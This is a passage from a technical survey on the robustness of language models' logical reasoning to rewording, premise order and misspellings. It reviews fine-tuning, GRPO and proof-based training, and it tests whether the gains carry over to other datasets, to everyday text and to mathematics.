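On reworded premises, the probe's score at one late layer fell as the line grew longer, from 0.98 with 16 people to 0.75 with 64 and 0.54 with 256, where 0.5 is guessing. A strong bias toward "yes" can't explain this drop, because the probe could no longer read the answer at that layer. The answer might still have been present elsewhere in the model, or in a form that a simple probe can't detect. These tests also used only 30 pairs per length.

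In another experiment, they switched off four of Qwen3-8B's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The model lost information about the problem, which made its answers more consistent but less accurate. It gave the same answer to both wordings 93% of the time, up from 81%, but its accuracy on the original wording fell from 64.5% to 59.0%.

Models that answer immediately may fail at inference because they have too few layers for the argument. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, each layer performs one step, so the number of layers limits the length of the argument. Vompa and Tammet found that models with up to 128 layers could answer immediately and still match written-out reasoning, as long as the problems needed no more steps than those in training. On deeper problems, writing out the steps still worked better. If a chain of thought fixes errors on long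 arguments but not on short reworded ones, the model probably failed at inference on the long arguments and misread the reworded ones.

Song and colleagues attribute part of models' sensitivity to premise order to causal masking, a feature of the architecture that makes a model process each word using only the words before it. When Vompa and Tammet let their small models see the whole problem at once, accuracy on immediate answers to unfamiliar problems rose by about 8 points, with a wide margin of error. Masking doesn't explain every order effect, though. Putting the facts first should help a masked model, because it can then check each rule against facts it has already read, but Ariyani and colleagues found that this order was the worst for their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The order's difference from the training data seems a better explanation there.

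Typing errors can cause trouble even earlier, because models read text in tokens and a misspelling such as "reaspn" breaks a familiar word into odd fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these fragments draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Restoring normal attention without correcting the misspellings lowered accuracy further. Restoring both attention and the words recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models.

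Zhu and colleagues have weaker evidence that fragments matter more than length. In prompts of equal length, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors, only two points lower than with harmless padding, and it scored higher with swapped letters than with the padding. Their datasets also tested reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, not logic. Replacing "in front of" with "behind" doesn't break up any words, so this mechanism probably has little to do with the ordering results.

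### What "correlation rather than causation" could mean

Liu and colleagues contrast surface correlations with causal relationships, but "causal" can't refer here to what causes the fact stated in a conclusion, because that fact may come before the one we infer it from. Given "Everyone who may use the garage has signed the safety form", we can infer that a person who may use the garage has signed the form, although they presumably signed it before they got permission.

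The number of rules affects how often the answer is True, because adding rules makes more conclusions provable. But the number alone doesn't determine the answer to any particular problem.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) more usefully defines a correlation as spurious when it no longer holds in the problems a model meets later. The paper adds that supervised fine-tuning on a narrow domain usually introduces strong correlations of this kind. By this definition, the training data alone can't show whether a feature is spurious. For example, more rules make True more likely in both of Zhang and colleagues' methods, but the pattern differs between them, so a model that has learned the pattern from one method will misjudge problems from the other.

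Experiments can still show what causes a model's answers, as those on the names list and the truth direction do. The evidence that BERT uses the rule count comes close to showing this. None of these experiments tested a model fine-tuned on FOLIO, so Liu and colleagues' explanation remains a guess for that dataset.

### From symptom to test

Several of these causes can be at work in the same model, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

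| Symptom | Cause to test first | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on problems from another generator | Statistical features | Edit problems so that the answer changes but the counts stay the same |
| The model fails on edited training problems more often than on edited new ones | Memorisation | Retrain without some of the problems and test them again |
| Errors favour conclusions that are true in reality | Prior belief | Run the same argument with plausible, absurd and made-up words |
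| One phrasing causes most of the errors | Misreading | Ask the model to restate each premise, or supply the restatement |
| Accuracy falls as arguments need more steps, in every phrasing | Failure to infer | Keep the text length fixed, vary the number of steps, and supply an intermediate conclusion |
| The model says "yes" to nearly everything when certain words appear | Answer habit | Reverse the question, and replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels |
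| Misspellings hurt but added filler doesn't | Broken-up words | Correct the spelling, and compare with filler of the same length |

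## Training a model to withstand changes in wording and premises

If a model fails when its premises are shuffled, the natural fix is to train it on shuffled premises, which will probably improve its performance on them. But the model may only have become familiar with more orderings, without learning that order doesn't matter, and the training may have made it worse at something else. Researchers can check for both problems within one kind of task before testing whether the gains extend to other datasets and subjects.

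### Duplicated and rearranged premises

Ariyani and colleagues tried two ways to fix Llama-3.1-8B's drop in accuracy when they duplicated premises or moved the plain facts to the start. First, they retrained the model after adding up to ten copies of existing premises to each training problem. The retrained model handled duplicates better, but duplicates still lowered its accuracy on label priority, one of the two test sets from outside the training process.

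For the second, they used four arrangements of the training problems: the original order, a random order, facts last and facts first. Each arrangement was equally common at every number of steps, and separately among the conclusions that followed and those that didn't, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the arrangement. This narrowed the gap between arrangements. But the model did worse on three-step label-priority problems, where it had scored 98% before the repair. Part of that decline could be ordinary variation between training runs. Still, a model can become less sensitive to order and less accurate at the same time, and a tester who looked only at the gap would miss the drop in accuracy.

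### Shuffled copies of FOLIO

*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models on FOLIO's 1,001 training problems, with and without a shuffled copy of each problem. It tested them on 203 problems in the published order and on 406 shuffled versions. It also tested the models before fine-tuning, so its results directly compare FOLIO-trained models with the originals, at least for premise order.

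| Model | Training | Published order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 57.6% | 55.2% |
| | FOLIO | 63.5% | 61.8% |
| | FOLIO and shuffled copies | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 39.2% | 35.5% |
| | FOLIO | 53.7% | 51.7% |
| | FOLIO and shuffled copies | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| | FOLIO | 54.7% | 55.2% |
| | FOLIO and shuffled copies | 62.1% | 61.8% |

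Ordinary fine-tuning on FOLIO didn't make these models more sensitive to order. The gap between original and shuffled problems shrank for both Llama models, and Mistral did slightly better on shuffled problems both before and after fine-tuning. This counts against Liu and colleagues' claim for one easy kind of change, though total scores can hide many changes in individual answers.

The shuffled copies raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points in both orders, but Llama-3-8B's gap between the two orders grew from 1.7 points to 3.0, a change of two or three problems. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from reducing order sensitivity, which was already small. Perhaps a second version of each problem makes it harder to memorise the exact text. Longer training doesn't seem to be the reason, because when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps, those trained on the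 shuffled data still did better.

Training on more shuffled copies of each problem doesn't always improve accuracy. On RuleTaker, accuracy in the original order rose from about 77% with one copy per problem to 83% with three, then fell to 78% with five.

### A repair that adds a shortcut

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, worked with multiple-choice exam questions from ReClor and two versions of LogiQA. They changed questions by shuffling the four options, by replacing the right option with "none of the other options is correct", or by doing both. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with both changes applied to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 50% of the training questions, keeping the size of each training set the same. These are the accuracies at the two extremes:

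| Test questions | LogiQA 2.0, 0% changed | 50% changed | LogiQA, 0% changed | 50% changed | ReClor, 0% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1% | 35.4% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 16.8% | 15.4% |
| Options shuffled | 21.2% | 21.0% | 34.9% | 5.4% | 52.8% | 14.0% |
| Right option replaced | 36.6% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 67.3% | 23.6% | 16.6% |
| Both | 15.5% | 79.2% | 22.7% | 65.6% | 27.2% | 16.4% |

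Bao and colleagues conclude that a high share of changed data helps when the training set has more than 10,000 questions, as LogiQA 2.0 does. They write that it improved accuracy on all four versions of that dataset, but accuracy with shuffled options stayed at 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A simpler explanation for the large gains is that the model learned to pick "none of the other options is correct" whenever it appears, because it is always the right answer in these questions. A model that did this every time would score 100% on the last two rows without reading anything else. The LogiQA results resemble this pattern, with accuracy rising to 67% on questions that include the phrase and falling to about 5% on those that don't. To make the model check the other options, the training data would also need questions where the phrase appears but is the wrong answer.

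Alpaca-7B is a weak model, and several of its scores are below chance even without changed data, so we can infer little about current models from the percentages. The flaw in the design would also affect a stronger model, which might learn the shortcut faster.

Training can also remove a symptom of a failure without fixing the failure itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly when irrelevant text fills the prompt. Fine-tuning with such text restored the length of their reasoning on mathematics problems, but irrelevant text still lowered their accuracy. The choice of irrelevant text may also matter. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), training on the most distracting text produced the most robust models, including on out-of-distribution problems, and worked better than training on a mixture of easy and hard distractions.

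### Equivalent pairs, a consistency loss and GRPO

A trainer can show a model both wordings rather than rely on it to infer that they are equivalent. Jiang and Zhai did this with Qwen3.5-9B, using their questions about who comes first in a line, which the model answered immediately with "yes" or "no". They left "in front of" and "behind" out of training to test whether the fix would also work for new words.

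For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 5,700 orderings using six other relations, such as arrival order, seniority and left/right. Each ordering came with four questions, each in two wordings, for a total of 45,600 examples. One training version treated the two wordings as separate examples, another presented them as a pair, and a third added a consistency loss, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities for the two wordings move apart. The loss included a correction for chance agreement.

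All three versions reached 100% on the relations they had trained on. On "in front of" and "behind", they were hardly different from the untrained model:

| Training | Original wording | Reworded | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Supervised, separate examples | 56.4% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Supervised, pairs | 54.5% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Supervised, pairs with consistency loss | 56.2% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
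| GRPO | 81.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |

For GRPO, Jiang and Zhai gave the model every problem in four wordings and sampled four answers to each wording. An answer's reward was

r = c + b/2

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus b depends on a, the share of answers to the *other* wordings that agree with this one, and on q, the share of "yes" among all sixteen answers:

b = a − (q² + (1 − q)²), or 0 if that is negative

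Suppose "yes" is right, and the model gives it in three of four answers to one wording and in all twelve answers to the other wordings. Then q is 15/16, and the agreement expected by chance is about 0.88. A "yes" to the first wording earns 1 + (1 − 0.88)/2, or about 1.06, and the "no" earns 0.

GRPO next takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average of the four rewards, and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the bonus. Rewards of 1.06, 1.06, 1.06 and 0 are 1, 1, 1 and 0 multiplied by 1.06, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. The reward was meant to encourage agreement, but the training only reinforced right answers.

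GRPO compares four answers to each wording, and if all four are the same, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. This happened for every wording in 572 of the 600 training steps, so the whole gain came from the other 28. That seems very few for learning a new skill. A probe could already recover the right answers on short lines before training, so perhaps GRPO mainly taught the model to use information it already had.

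Jiang and Zhai then compared all sixteen answers together, which lets the bonus for agreement have an effect. The bonus raised invariance by 1.8 points in one pair of runs and 0.2 in another. Changing only the random seed could shift invariance by 2.8 points, so there is no good evidence that rewarding agreement helps.

The gains from GRPO extended to new words. On twelve relations kept out of training, invariance rose from 60.0% to 83.5% and accuracy on reworded problems from 60.2% to 83.7%. On the nine relations that shared no words with the training relations, invariance rose from 59.9% to 82.1%. These figures come from the better of two runs, which Jiang and Zhai chose by its invariance on the same twelve relations. The other run's invariance was 81.3% on the twelve relations and 67.3% on "in front of" and "behind".

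The GRPO runs used 19 relations and the supervised runs used six, and that variety alone might explain why the repair carried over to new words. The runs also differed in amount of training and in settings, including a learning rate twenty times higher for the supervised runs. The results therefore do not show that GRPO beats supervised fine-tuning in general. A fair comparison would at least give both methods the same 19 relations.

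The improvement from GRPO training on lines of 16 to 128 people did not extend to longer lines. With 256, 512 and 1,024 people, the model's agreement between wordings of the front/behind problems was below chance. Agreement also stayed near chance for the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward".

GRPO made Qwen3.5-9B clearly more consistent, but the inconsistency that remained depended mostly on wording. Before GRPO, the model gave the same answer 64.8% of the time when an identical prompt was sent twice and 57.3% of the time when the prompt was reworded. The difference was only 7.5 points, so much of the inconsistency was random. After GRPO, the figures were 93.7% and 73.3%, a difference of 20.4 points.

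### Training on proofs

A model that learns to write out a proof has less room for shortcuts, because it has to get every step right. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 models on 9,000 generated proofs in a logic whose only connective is "if... then". A program checked that each line of a proof was an assumption, an instance of one of two axioms, or a statement "q" derived from "p" and "if p then q".

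To vary the proofs, they used a method called Template Transformation, which replaces each letter with a random expression throughout the proof. For example, a seven-line proof derives "if p then r" from "if p then q" and "if q then r". Replacing p with "if s then t", q with "s" and r with "if t then s" changes all seven lines, but each still follows for the same reason. This is like replacing the garage with a library, except that the new parts can have their own structure.

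| Depth of proof | 8B model, without transformation | With | 1B model, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 98% | 52% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 66% | 30% | 30% |
| 13 | 28% | 32% | 2% | 4% |

Each depth had 50 test proofs, so the larger model's gain at depth 13 is only two proofs, even though the training data included proofs of that depth. The method helped both models much more with complicated expressions than with long proofs, as we would expect, since substitution makes the expressions more complicated without changing the steps. The models trained on transformed proofs had already seen expressions nested at least as deeply as the complicated ones in the test, although Xia and colleagues describe the test expressions as out-of-distribution. Xia and colleagues applied the transformation with a probability of 70%, and accuracy on complicated expressions fell sharply at higher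 rates.

The goal was provable in every problem, so a model trained on them gets no practice at recognising when nothing follows. Recognising this seemed to be the main difficulty for the fine-tuned models in RobustLR.

FOLIO has no such proofs for its training problems, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning steps from the formulas and the right answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on shuffled problems was 73.6% after training on these steps and 61.8% after training on answers alone. Adding copies of the training examples with the steps in a different valid order raised it to 76.8% and nearly eliminated the gap between accuracy on shuffled problems and on problems in their published order. For the other two models, accuracy also rose but the gap hardly changed.

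When the steps are reordered, each one must still come after the steps it depends on. When He and colleagues shuffled the steps without regard to these dependencies, Llama-3-8B scored 69.2% on shuffled problems. Shuffling both premises and steps also did worse than reordering the steps alone.

If a model improves after training on written reasoning steps, that doesn't prove it learned the logic of each step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that, in mathematics, training on steps beat training on answers alone, even when some of the steps were missing or wrong.

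### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning usually checks only the final answer and leaves the model to find its own reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, and measured whether the model's reasoning was verifiable and whether it affected the answer.

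Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. To measure it, researchers cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changes, the model's answer was already set before it started writing.

Reasoning is sufficient if it is complete enough for someone else to use. To test this, the answer was removed from the text and GPT-4o-mini was asked to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the reasoning is sufficient, both attempts should give the same result.

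Accuracy generally improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained with written reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

The opposing view comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which proves that GRPO favours correct reasoning under certain assumptions. Suppose that a share p of the model's chains of thought are correct. A correct one leads to the right answer with probability α, and an incorrect one with a lower probability β. The average reward is

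pα + (1 − p)β

A correct chain is above this average by (1 − p)(α − β), and an incorrect one is below it by p(α − β). With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the average is 0.55, so correct chains are 0.35 above it and incorrect ones 0.15 below. GRPO therefore makes correct chains more common.

Both results can be true, because the effect depends on the difference between α and β. If a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, the two are nearly equal and there is little for GRPO to reinforce. Deductive tasks are also vulnerable because they have only three possible answers, so a worthless argument followed by a guess is right a third of the time. Rewarding the model only if it solves both the "or" and the "and" version of a problem would reduce the chance of guessing correctly to a ninth. None of these studies tried this, but it looks worth trying.

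Yu and colleagues tested two remedies for low causal importance and sufficiency. The first was to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on reasoning written by o3-mini, without the answers. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and accuracy also improved. The second remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

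Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid. A clear argument containing a fallacy could score well on both if the model relied on that argument and GPT-4o-mini followed it to the same answer. A trainer would need something like Xia and colleagues' proof checker to reward sound reasoning directly.

### Choosing what to train on and what to hold out

It makes sense to train on the changes that cause errors, which may not be the easiest ones to generate. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked models 350 questions in five versions each. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the basic versions right but was consistent across all five versions for only 60.3% of the questions. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 84.6% on double negations. Simple rephrasings caused few problems, so training that model on thousands of paraphrases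 would do little to help.

The held-out changes should include close relatives of the trained ones as well as different kinds. For the garage problem, a division might look like this:

| Train on | Hold out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled premises | Duplicated premises |
| Contrapositives of rules with one condition | Contrapositives of rules containing "or" |
| "Or" changed to "and" | "Anyone with a permit or a pass" changed to "only people with a permit or a pass" |
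| Up to four irrelevant sentences | Ten irrelevant sentences |
| Arguments of up to four steps | Arguments of six steps |

A reasonable procedure is then:

1. Test the untrained model on every change in both columns, and send the original prompts twice.
2. Balance the training data so that no sign of a change predicts the answer. If "and" appears in a rule, Dana should have both documents in some problems and only one in others.
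3. Train a second model on the same number of unchanged problems, for the same number of steps. Otherwise the benefit of more training may look like a repair.
4. Choose the number of changed copies, and the best training run, on a separate validation set. The held-out changes are no longer a fair test once they have influenced a choice.
5. Repeat the first step with both trained models, and compare robust correctness for each change and each length separately.

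If training has merely moved a weakness, the last comparison should show it. A smaller gap between wordings isn't enough to show that a model has become more robust, as another of Jiang and Zhai's tests illustrates. On a held-out relation about the depth of objects, supervised fine-tuning reduced the difference between the original and reworded scores from 6.6 points to 0.3, but it did so by lowering both. The original score fell from 82.3% to 75.7% and the reworded score from 89.0% to 76.0%, while invariance fell from 83.0% to 69.5%.

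A model's overall score can also stay the same while its performance on different types of question changes. When Gu and Chen gave GPT-5.4 more reasoning effort, it improved on nested negations but got worse on questions involving words like "all" and "some", so its overall consistency stayed the same. Training could have the same effect, which would be visible only if each type of question were scored separately.

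## Testing whether the gains carry over to new domains

A company that fine-tunes a model on logic problems usually wants it to reason better about something else, such as contracts or safety cases. When an improvement carries over to material outside the training data, researchers call it transfer, and some kinds of transfer ask more of a model than others. A model trained on garage problems of up to four steps could face any of these tests:

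| Degree of transfer | Example |
|---|---|
| Longer chains | Eight rules separate Dana's permit from the conclusion |
| New rule forms | "Nobody may use the garage unless the gate is open" |
| Another logic dataset | FOLIO's story about Tom the turkey |
| Natural text on a new subject | The same kind of inference, buried in an insurance policy |
| A different kind of task | A mathematics problem, or a dispute over what "accessory" means in law |

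Accuracy transfers if the trained model solves more of the new problems than the untrained one. Robustness transfers if it solves more of them in every wording. Accuracy can transfer without robustness. Suppose an untrained model solves 50 of 100 insurance questions as written, and 45 of those 50 in a reworded form as well. After training, it solves 60 as written but still only 45 in both forms. Its accuracy has risen by ten points, but its robust correctness hasn't changed.

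Few studies measure whether robustness transfers to new domains. Jiang and Zhai came close when they found that GRPO made a model more consistent on new relation words, but those words belonged to the same ordering task. The studies that test transfer between datasets or subjects report only accuracy.

### Longer chains

Much of the training material comes from synthetic corpora, large collections of logic problems written by a program. In 2024 Morishita and colleagues proposed one designed to cover logical inference broadly and systematically. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to write out solutions to logic problems. They used 9,500 problems from the Morishita group's FLD dataset, with proofs of up to 15 steps, and 3,200 three-step problems from ProntoQA, a generated dataset about invented categories. They then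 used their evaluation framework, FineLogic, to test the models on FLD problems of up to 19 steps and ProntoQA problems of five steps.

With solutions written in English, Llama's accuracy on ProntoQA rose from 64.6% to 99.6% and Qwen's from 90.6% to 97.4%. On FLD as a whole, Llama rose from 31.7% to 67.5% and Qwen from 46.6% to 71.0%, though most of those problems were no longer than the training ones. At 16 to 19 steps, accuracy was roughly 10% lower than at 12 to 15. The models could therefore solve problems slightly longer than those they had trained on, but the longest test problems had only four more steps than the longest training ones.

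*Logical Phase Transitions* measures difficulty more broadly, by adding up a problem's logical operators and reasoning steps. Over nine groups of increasing complexity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy falls from 95.0% to 33.3%, the level expected from guessing. The paper describes an abrupt collapse, comparable to water freezing, and reports that fine-tuning raises accuracy without moving the point of collapse. But the model's scores in the first six groups are 95%, 85%, 75%, 60%, 54% and 37%, which looks more like a steady decline. Training in stages, from simple problems to complex ones, also helped somewhat with the most difficult problems, raising the model's chain-of-thought accuracy in the hardest of three difficulty bands from 39.4% to 46.8%.

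### Other logic datasets

The FineLogic experiments also compared four ways of writing the training solutions. The first used ordinary English. The second defined symbols for the names and properties, translated the premises, and reasoned in logical notation. The third shortened the second by keeping only the premises the proof needed, and the fourth used symbols without defining them. None of the training problems came from FOLIO or from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no problems that take four or five steps.

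| | Llama, FOLIO | Llama, Multi-LogiEval | Qwen, Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked directly | 54.7% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, worked examples in the prompt | 46.5% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| Trained on English solutions | 57.1% | 71.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained on symbols with definitions | 56.2% | 59.7% | 57.7% |
| Trained on shortened symbolic solutions | 54.7% | 50.8% | 61.0% |
| Trained on symbols without definitions | 48.3% | 53.9% | 58.7% |

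English solutions worked best in all three columns. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because models learn mostly from natural language before fine-tuning. A model that reasons in symbols also has to translate the new text correctly first, and FOLIO's English is far more varied than FLD's.

On FOLIO, Llama's gain from English solutions is five problems out of 203. The Multi-LogiEval gains are much larger, but both untrained models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than weak deduction probably lowered their scores. They may have given answers in an unusable format or declined to choose between yes and no. Worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced 19 of Llama's 31 points of improvement and 24 of Qwen's 27.

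Training also improved the written solutions. GPT-4.1-mini judged every step valid in 40.9% of solutions from Llama trained on English, compared with 4.5% from the untrained model with examples in its prompt. Training on symbols with definitions gave 35.0%, but it raised the share of solutions in which each step applied a single rule from 13.0% to 24.7%. Someone who needs to check a model's proofs might prefer the symbolic version despite its lower accuracy. The main results give one figure per model, so they don't show whether the steps stayed valid on FOLIO.

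In *Logical Phase Transitions*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at a time and tested each version on the others. The table shows the scores with a chain of thought. The last column is for the model trained in stages on 15,800 problems from a new generated dataset.

| Test set | Untrained | FOLIO-trained | ProofWriter-trained | ProverQA-trained | Trained in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
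| FOLIO | 66.2% | 63.7% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| ProofWriter | 55.2% | 56.3% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 60.7% |
| ProntoQA | 67.6% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ProverQA | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 64.2% |

The FOLIO-trained model did worse on FOLIO, by five problems out of 204, and better on ProntoQA, by 19 out of 500. If it had simply learned FOLIO's quirks, we would expect the reverse. The drop on FOLIO is weak evidence that training on FOLIO does harm, because the model saw only about 1,000 problems, once each, in batches of 48, or about 21 updates. In the experiments with shuffled premises, longer training on FOLIO raised the accuracy of two out of three models.

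Training in stages improved the scores on three generated datasets but not on FOLIO. ProverQA wasn't really new to this model, because the model's training problems came from an extension of the program behind ProverQA. ProofWriter and ProntoQA were new, and the model solved 33 more of the 600 ProofWriter problems and 22 more of the 500 ProntoQA problems. Llama's results with FineLogic were similar, with large gains on generated problems and a small one on FOLIO. Skills seem to transfer more easily from one program's problems to another's than to text that people wrote, although FOLIO's small size and wrong labels would also hide a modest gain.

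### Translating unfamiliar problems

When a theorem prover does the deduction, the language model has to transfer its skill at translating problems into logic. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on logical translations of ProofWriter and FOLIO problems. GPT-4o wrote the ProofWriter translations, and a prover helped to filter out faulty ones. The researchers then tested the models on 500 problems from ProntoQA and 500 from the hard part of ProverQA. In this table, the figure before each arrow is for the model before fine-tuning, with five examples in its prompt. A problem counts as readable if the prover could run its formulas.

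| Model | ProntoQA, readable | ProntoQA, right | ProverQA, readable | ProverQA, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% → 51.8% | 0.8% → 23.2% | 28.4% → 65.8% | 9.4% → 33.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.4% → 44.6% | 2.6% → 30.6% | 48.4% → 42.2% | 18.2% → 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.4% → 55.6% | 0.4% → 21.6% | 7.6% → 50.4% | 3.0% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% → 62.2% | 1.2% → 51.6% | 0.0% → 64.8% | 0.0% → 40.8% |

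Every model improved on both new datasets, but much of the gain came from writing formulas that the prover could read. Before training, about a third of Gemma's readable ProverQA translations led to the right answer. If that share had stayed the same, the increase in readable translations alone would have raised its accuracy from 9.4% to about 22%, accounting for half of the actual gain. Phi-4-mini, by contrast, produced fewer readable translations of ProverQA after training but got more answers right, so its readable translations must have become more accurate.

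One common error was to use a property inconsistently, for example writing Signed(dana) in one formula and Signed(dana, form) in another. Thatikonda and colleagues reduced some kinds of error by having the model list its properties before writing the formulas in a separate step. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ProntoQA from 51.6% to 64.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, did at least as well in the FineLogic tests when it answered directly, on what appears to be the same set of problems.

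New domains bring new properties to name, which may be the main obstacle to transfer here. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) trained models on about 36,000 sentences paired with formulas. Their best model produced an equivalent formula for 54.8% of test sentences, even when they ignored small differences in property names, and for 70.3% when they supplied the names. Many of the errors that look like bad logic seem to have come from choosing what to name properties and which ones to treat as separate.

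Vossel and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FOLIO, which was not in its training data. It got 39.7% of the arguments right, compared with 37.4% for an earlier Llama-2 model that had been trained on FOLIO. They conclude that training on FOLIO isn't strictly necessary, which is fair. But Llama-3.1 is also the newer model, so the comparison can't show that their data transfers better. Neither score is clearly better than the score a model would get by always answering True.

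### From formulas to everyday text

A harder test is to train a model on bare symbols and see whether it reasons better about ordinary text. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used three kinds of puzzle, one for each basic type of reasoning:

- For deduction, the model finds values that make a formula true. Given "(A or B) and not A", A must be false and B true.
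- For induction, it continues a sequence of numbers.
- For abduction, it works backwards from a goal to the facts that would have to hold for the goal to be true.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to reproduce reasoning written by two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B. Because they didn't remove wrong solutions and Llama-3.3-70B solved only 33% of the deduction test puzzles, much of its reasoning must have been faulty. They tried four training methods, two of which added new layers or blocks to the model. They tested the models on FOLIO, detective stories, two sets of questions about plausible explanations, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia that the models had to check.

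Deduction training raised Llama's FOLIO accuracy in all eight combinations of training method and source of reasoning, by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Qwen3-8B improved in six of the eight, by up to 4.1 points, and lost 3.3 and 6.6 points in the other two. Because the training puzzles contained no stories and no facts about the world, the gains are good evidence that some of the skill carried over from symbols to English.

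Averaged over all five tests, though, scores fell in 34 of the 64 set-ups, including 23 of the 32 for Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline gain of 14.6 points comes from one model that was trained on abduction and tested on WinoWhy, a set of questions about explanations. In another set-up, the same model's WinoWhy score fell by 27.7 points.

Cao and colleagues conclude that training on deduction generally transfers best, and their highest averages for Qwen3-8B support this. But when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Qwen's reasoning, deduction training lowered its average under all four methods, while abduction training raised it under three of them.

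They also use an example from FOLIO to show what they think the training taught. The premises state that Barutin Cove is on Snow Island, that Snow Island is in the South Shetland Islands, and that Antarctica "is located on the South Shetland Islands". The conclusion to test is that the cove is not in Antarctica. Before deduction training, Qwen3-8B relied on real geography and answered True. Afterward, its response called the premise odd but used it anyway and answered False, which the paper counts as correct.

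But the premises place both the cove and Antarctica in the same islands, which leaves open whether one contains the other, so the answer should be Uncertain. The trained model reached False by reversing the premise about Antarctica and reasoning that the islands must be part of it. The model had become more willing to accept a counterfactual premise, which is some improvement, but it then misread that premise, and its answer was scored as correct because it matched a doubtful label.

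### From puzzles to mathematics

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, so it can use puzzles that nobody has solved in advance. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small programs from about 100 keywords. Each program generates one kind of problem, such as finding the path with the lowest sum through a grid of numbers, and checks the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 16,000 problems from the 418 programs that remained after filtering, using a method closely related to GRPO.

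| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (harder versions) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The GSM8K result is the most impressive, because the model made about half as many errors on problems quite unlike the training puzzles. To check for overlap, He and colleagues compared short descriptions of the two sets and found an average similarity of 0.36, where 1 means identical. But the training also involved mathematics. The keywords included "Number Theory", "Geometry" and "Math Operations", and even the grid problem requires a good deal of addition. The result therefore shows that varied puzzles can improve a model's mathematics, but it doesn't show that practice at deduction does.

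The other gains deserve some skepticism. The keywords came partly from one problem in each BIG-Bench Hard task, so the test's topics influenced the training. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt included three worked examples. On the harder version, always giving each task's most common answer scores 13.1%, barely below the trained model's score.

These are also the most distant domains any of the six studies tested. None of the studies included legal text, although legal reasoning is one of the most common reasons people give for training models on logic.

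### Controls for a transfer claim

A higher score in a new domain can have causes unrelated to logic, so a study needs several controls to rule them out.

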